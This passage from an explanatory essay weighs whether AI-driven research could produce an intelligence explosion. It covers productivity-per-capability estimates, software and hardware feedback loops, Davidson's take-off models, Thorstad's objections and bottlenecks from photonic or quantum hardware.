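Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. The unknown quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a gain of more than about 15% in research productivity for each extra point on the index.

The best available evidence suggests that the productivity gain per point is below the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure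 is probably too high, but also that the benefit per point is rising.

The loop of AI improving AI might also fade because extra spending on AI agents brings diminishing returns. In a test of how cheaply agents could speed up the training of a small language model, they found the first improvements at low cost but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and extra spending on them kept producing results for longer.

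Two members of the team write that they do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). The estimate is a reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but it is not strong evidence about what AI could do in a few years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the point at which AI can replace researchers in more detail. By design, it leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it can't show how much new hardware would matter.

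### Loops that run through hardware

AI can also speed up its own progress by improving chips or building more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives rough estimates for each of these feedback loops on its own.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months to train a new model | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
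| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so returns in production need not diminish until materials or energy run short. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 90% if AI automates all three loops and no regulation, conflict or other human obstacle interferes.

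If human-level AI needed new hardware, take-off would probably resemble the most gradual scenario that Forethought finds plausible. In that scenario, better software and chip design are not enough to speed up progress, which continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 while industry expands. Progress then accelerates until AI's effective computing power doubles every few months or faster.

New hardware could matter even if silicon is enough for human-level AI. Forethought expects current kinds of chips to improve only about a hundredfold, close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 207-fold. The remaining factor of 10,000 would require technology near Landauer's limit. Photonic machines might then strongly affect how far an intelligence explosion goes without changing when it starts.

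In a report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured take-off from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) as the first. His model's median estimate for the length of take-off was three years. The model includes a loop in which AI speeds up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper and AI better.

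Algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, and training runs have grown four- to fivefold. Together these trends would close the 10,000-fold gap in about three and a half years. If hardware stopped growing and AI did not speed up algorithmic progress, better algorithms alone would take a little over eight years. In this model, a hardware freeze would slow take-off but would not stop it unless algorithms also stopped improving.

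Hardware research may not need much automation to matter. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which software research was fully automated, along with just 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years. But they calibrated it to trends in AI progress on conventional chips, and a technology still in the laboratory could respond to automation much more slowly.

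### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Some philosophers doubt that take-off would be explosive, whatever hardware human-level AI needs. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect its intelligence to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

Thorstad points out that fast growth often ends. In 1960 a well-known model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead. He also warns that one bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the program runs only ten times faster. Mining, factory construction and energy supply could all be such bottlenecks for AI.

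His main example of ideas becoming harder to find is the semiconductor industry, where the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years grew about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Yet Forethought uses the same history as evidence for acceleration. Eighteen-fold growth is about four doublings of research, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of research.

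Both readings are correct. Better chips don't produce more human researchers, so people had to keep recruiting them to maintain steady growth. Better chips would let an AI developer run more AI researchers, and at returns that high, progress would accelerate. Forethought expects returns to be lower for AI, which would supply thinking but not laboratory equipment, and lower still as chips approach physical limits. Thorstad's example therefore shows that human-driven progress requires more and more researchers, not that an AI-driven loop would fade.

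He also objects that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But a steady rise in a chess rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so whether the growth looks linear depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues' condition avoids this problem, because changing the scale for capability doesn't change the strength of the loop.

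Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is the most relevant to new hardware. If human-level AI needed a machine that didn't exist yet, better software might not remove that bottleneck. A photonic or quantum industry would need its own factories, materials and suppliers.

### Could AI on conventional chips develop the missing hardware?

Earlier AI systems might shorten the wait for human-level AI. A system that can't do everything a person can may still be good at the tasks involved in designing a light source or an error-correcting code, and people could do the rest. AI already does a growing share of AI research under human supervision, although most of that work is software.

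Suppose photonic or quantum hardware needs another 30 years of research at today's pace. If research continues at that pace for five years and then runs five times as fast, the remaining 25 years of work take five years, and the whole project takes 10. But if 40% of the remaining work can't go faster, that part still takes 10 years. The other 15 years of work take three, so the total is 5 + 10 + 3 = 18 years.

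The first two rows below use the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey. These are the workers' own estimates, and hardware laboratories might gain less.

| Speed-up after year five | If all remaining work speeds up | If 40% cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 23 years | 26 years |
| 2 times | 17.5 years | 22.5 years |
| 5 times | 10 years | 18 years |
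| Unlimited | 5 years | 15 years |

With 40% of the work fixed, even infinitely fast AI couldn't finish in under 15 years. Shortening the slow steps, perhaps by building several designs at once, would then help more than making the AI cleverer. These totals assume that the fixed work can't overlap with the rest. If it could, the project would finish sooner.

Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes between specialists and never reaches AI developers as training data, the tasks are more varied, and researchers have to test results in the physical world. The same obstacles apply to photonic and quantum laboratories, which have to make devices, cool some of them and find out why they fail. AI does best where it can check its answers quickly, so it should be better at designing a component in a trustworthy simulation than at finding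 out why a wafer of real components doesn't work.

Income from AI on conventional chips can pay for factories for new hardware, and companies will have a reason to build them if silicon stops improving. But while silicon keeps getting cheaper, it draws customers and investors away from possible replacements, perhaps including Great Sky's.

### Later or never

A delay doesn't by itself make a singularity less plausible. If the new machines work, manufacturers can produce them in quantity, and AI improves them faster than improvements become harder to find, an intelligence explosion could happen in 2070 for the same reasons as in 2030.

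A long delay makes the argument for new hardware harder to defend. Forethought estimates that the first AI to match top human experts might take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train, while a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would close that hundred-thousandfold gap in about ten and a half years. A thousand H100s at peak speed could then complete the training in about 12 days. After about 25 years, algorithms would have reached the full 10<sup>12</sup>-fold improvement that Forethought thinks possible. Progress may well slow long before then, but anyone who expects human-level AI to take 30 years because it needs new hardware has to explain why better software would not make that hardware unnecessary sooner.

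If silicon lacked only speed or efficiency, software improvements would help make up the shortfall while new hardware was being developed. They would not help if Penrose is right that no conventional program can reproduce human understanding. A singularity might then be impossible rather than delayed, because people might never build the machine AI would need.
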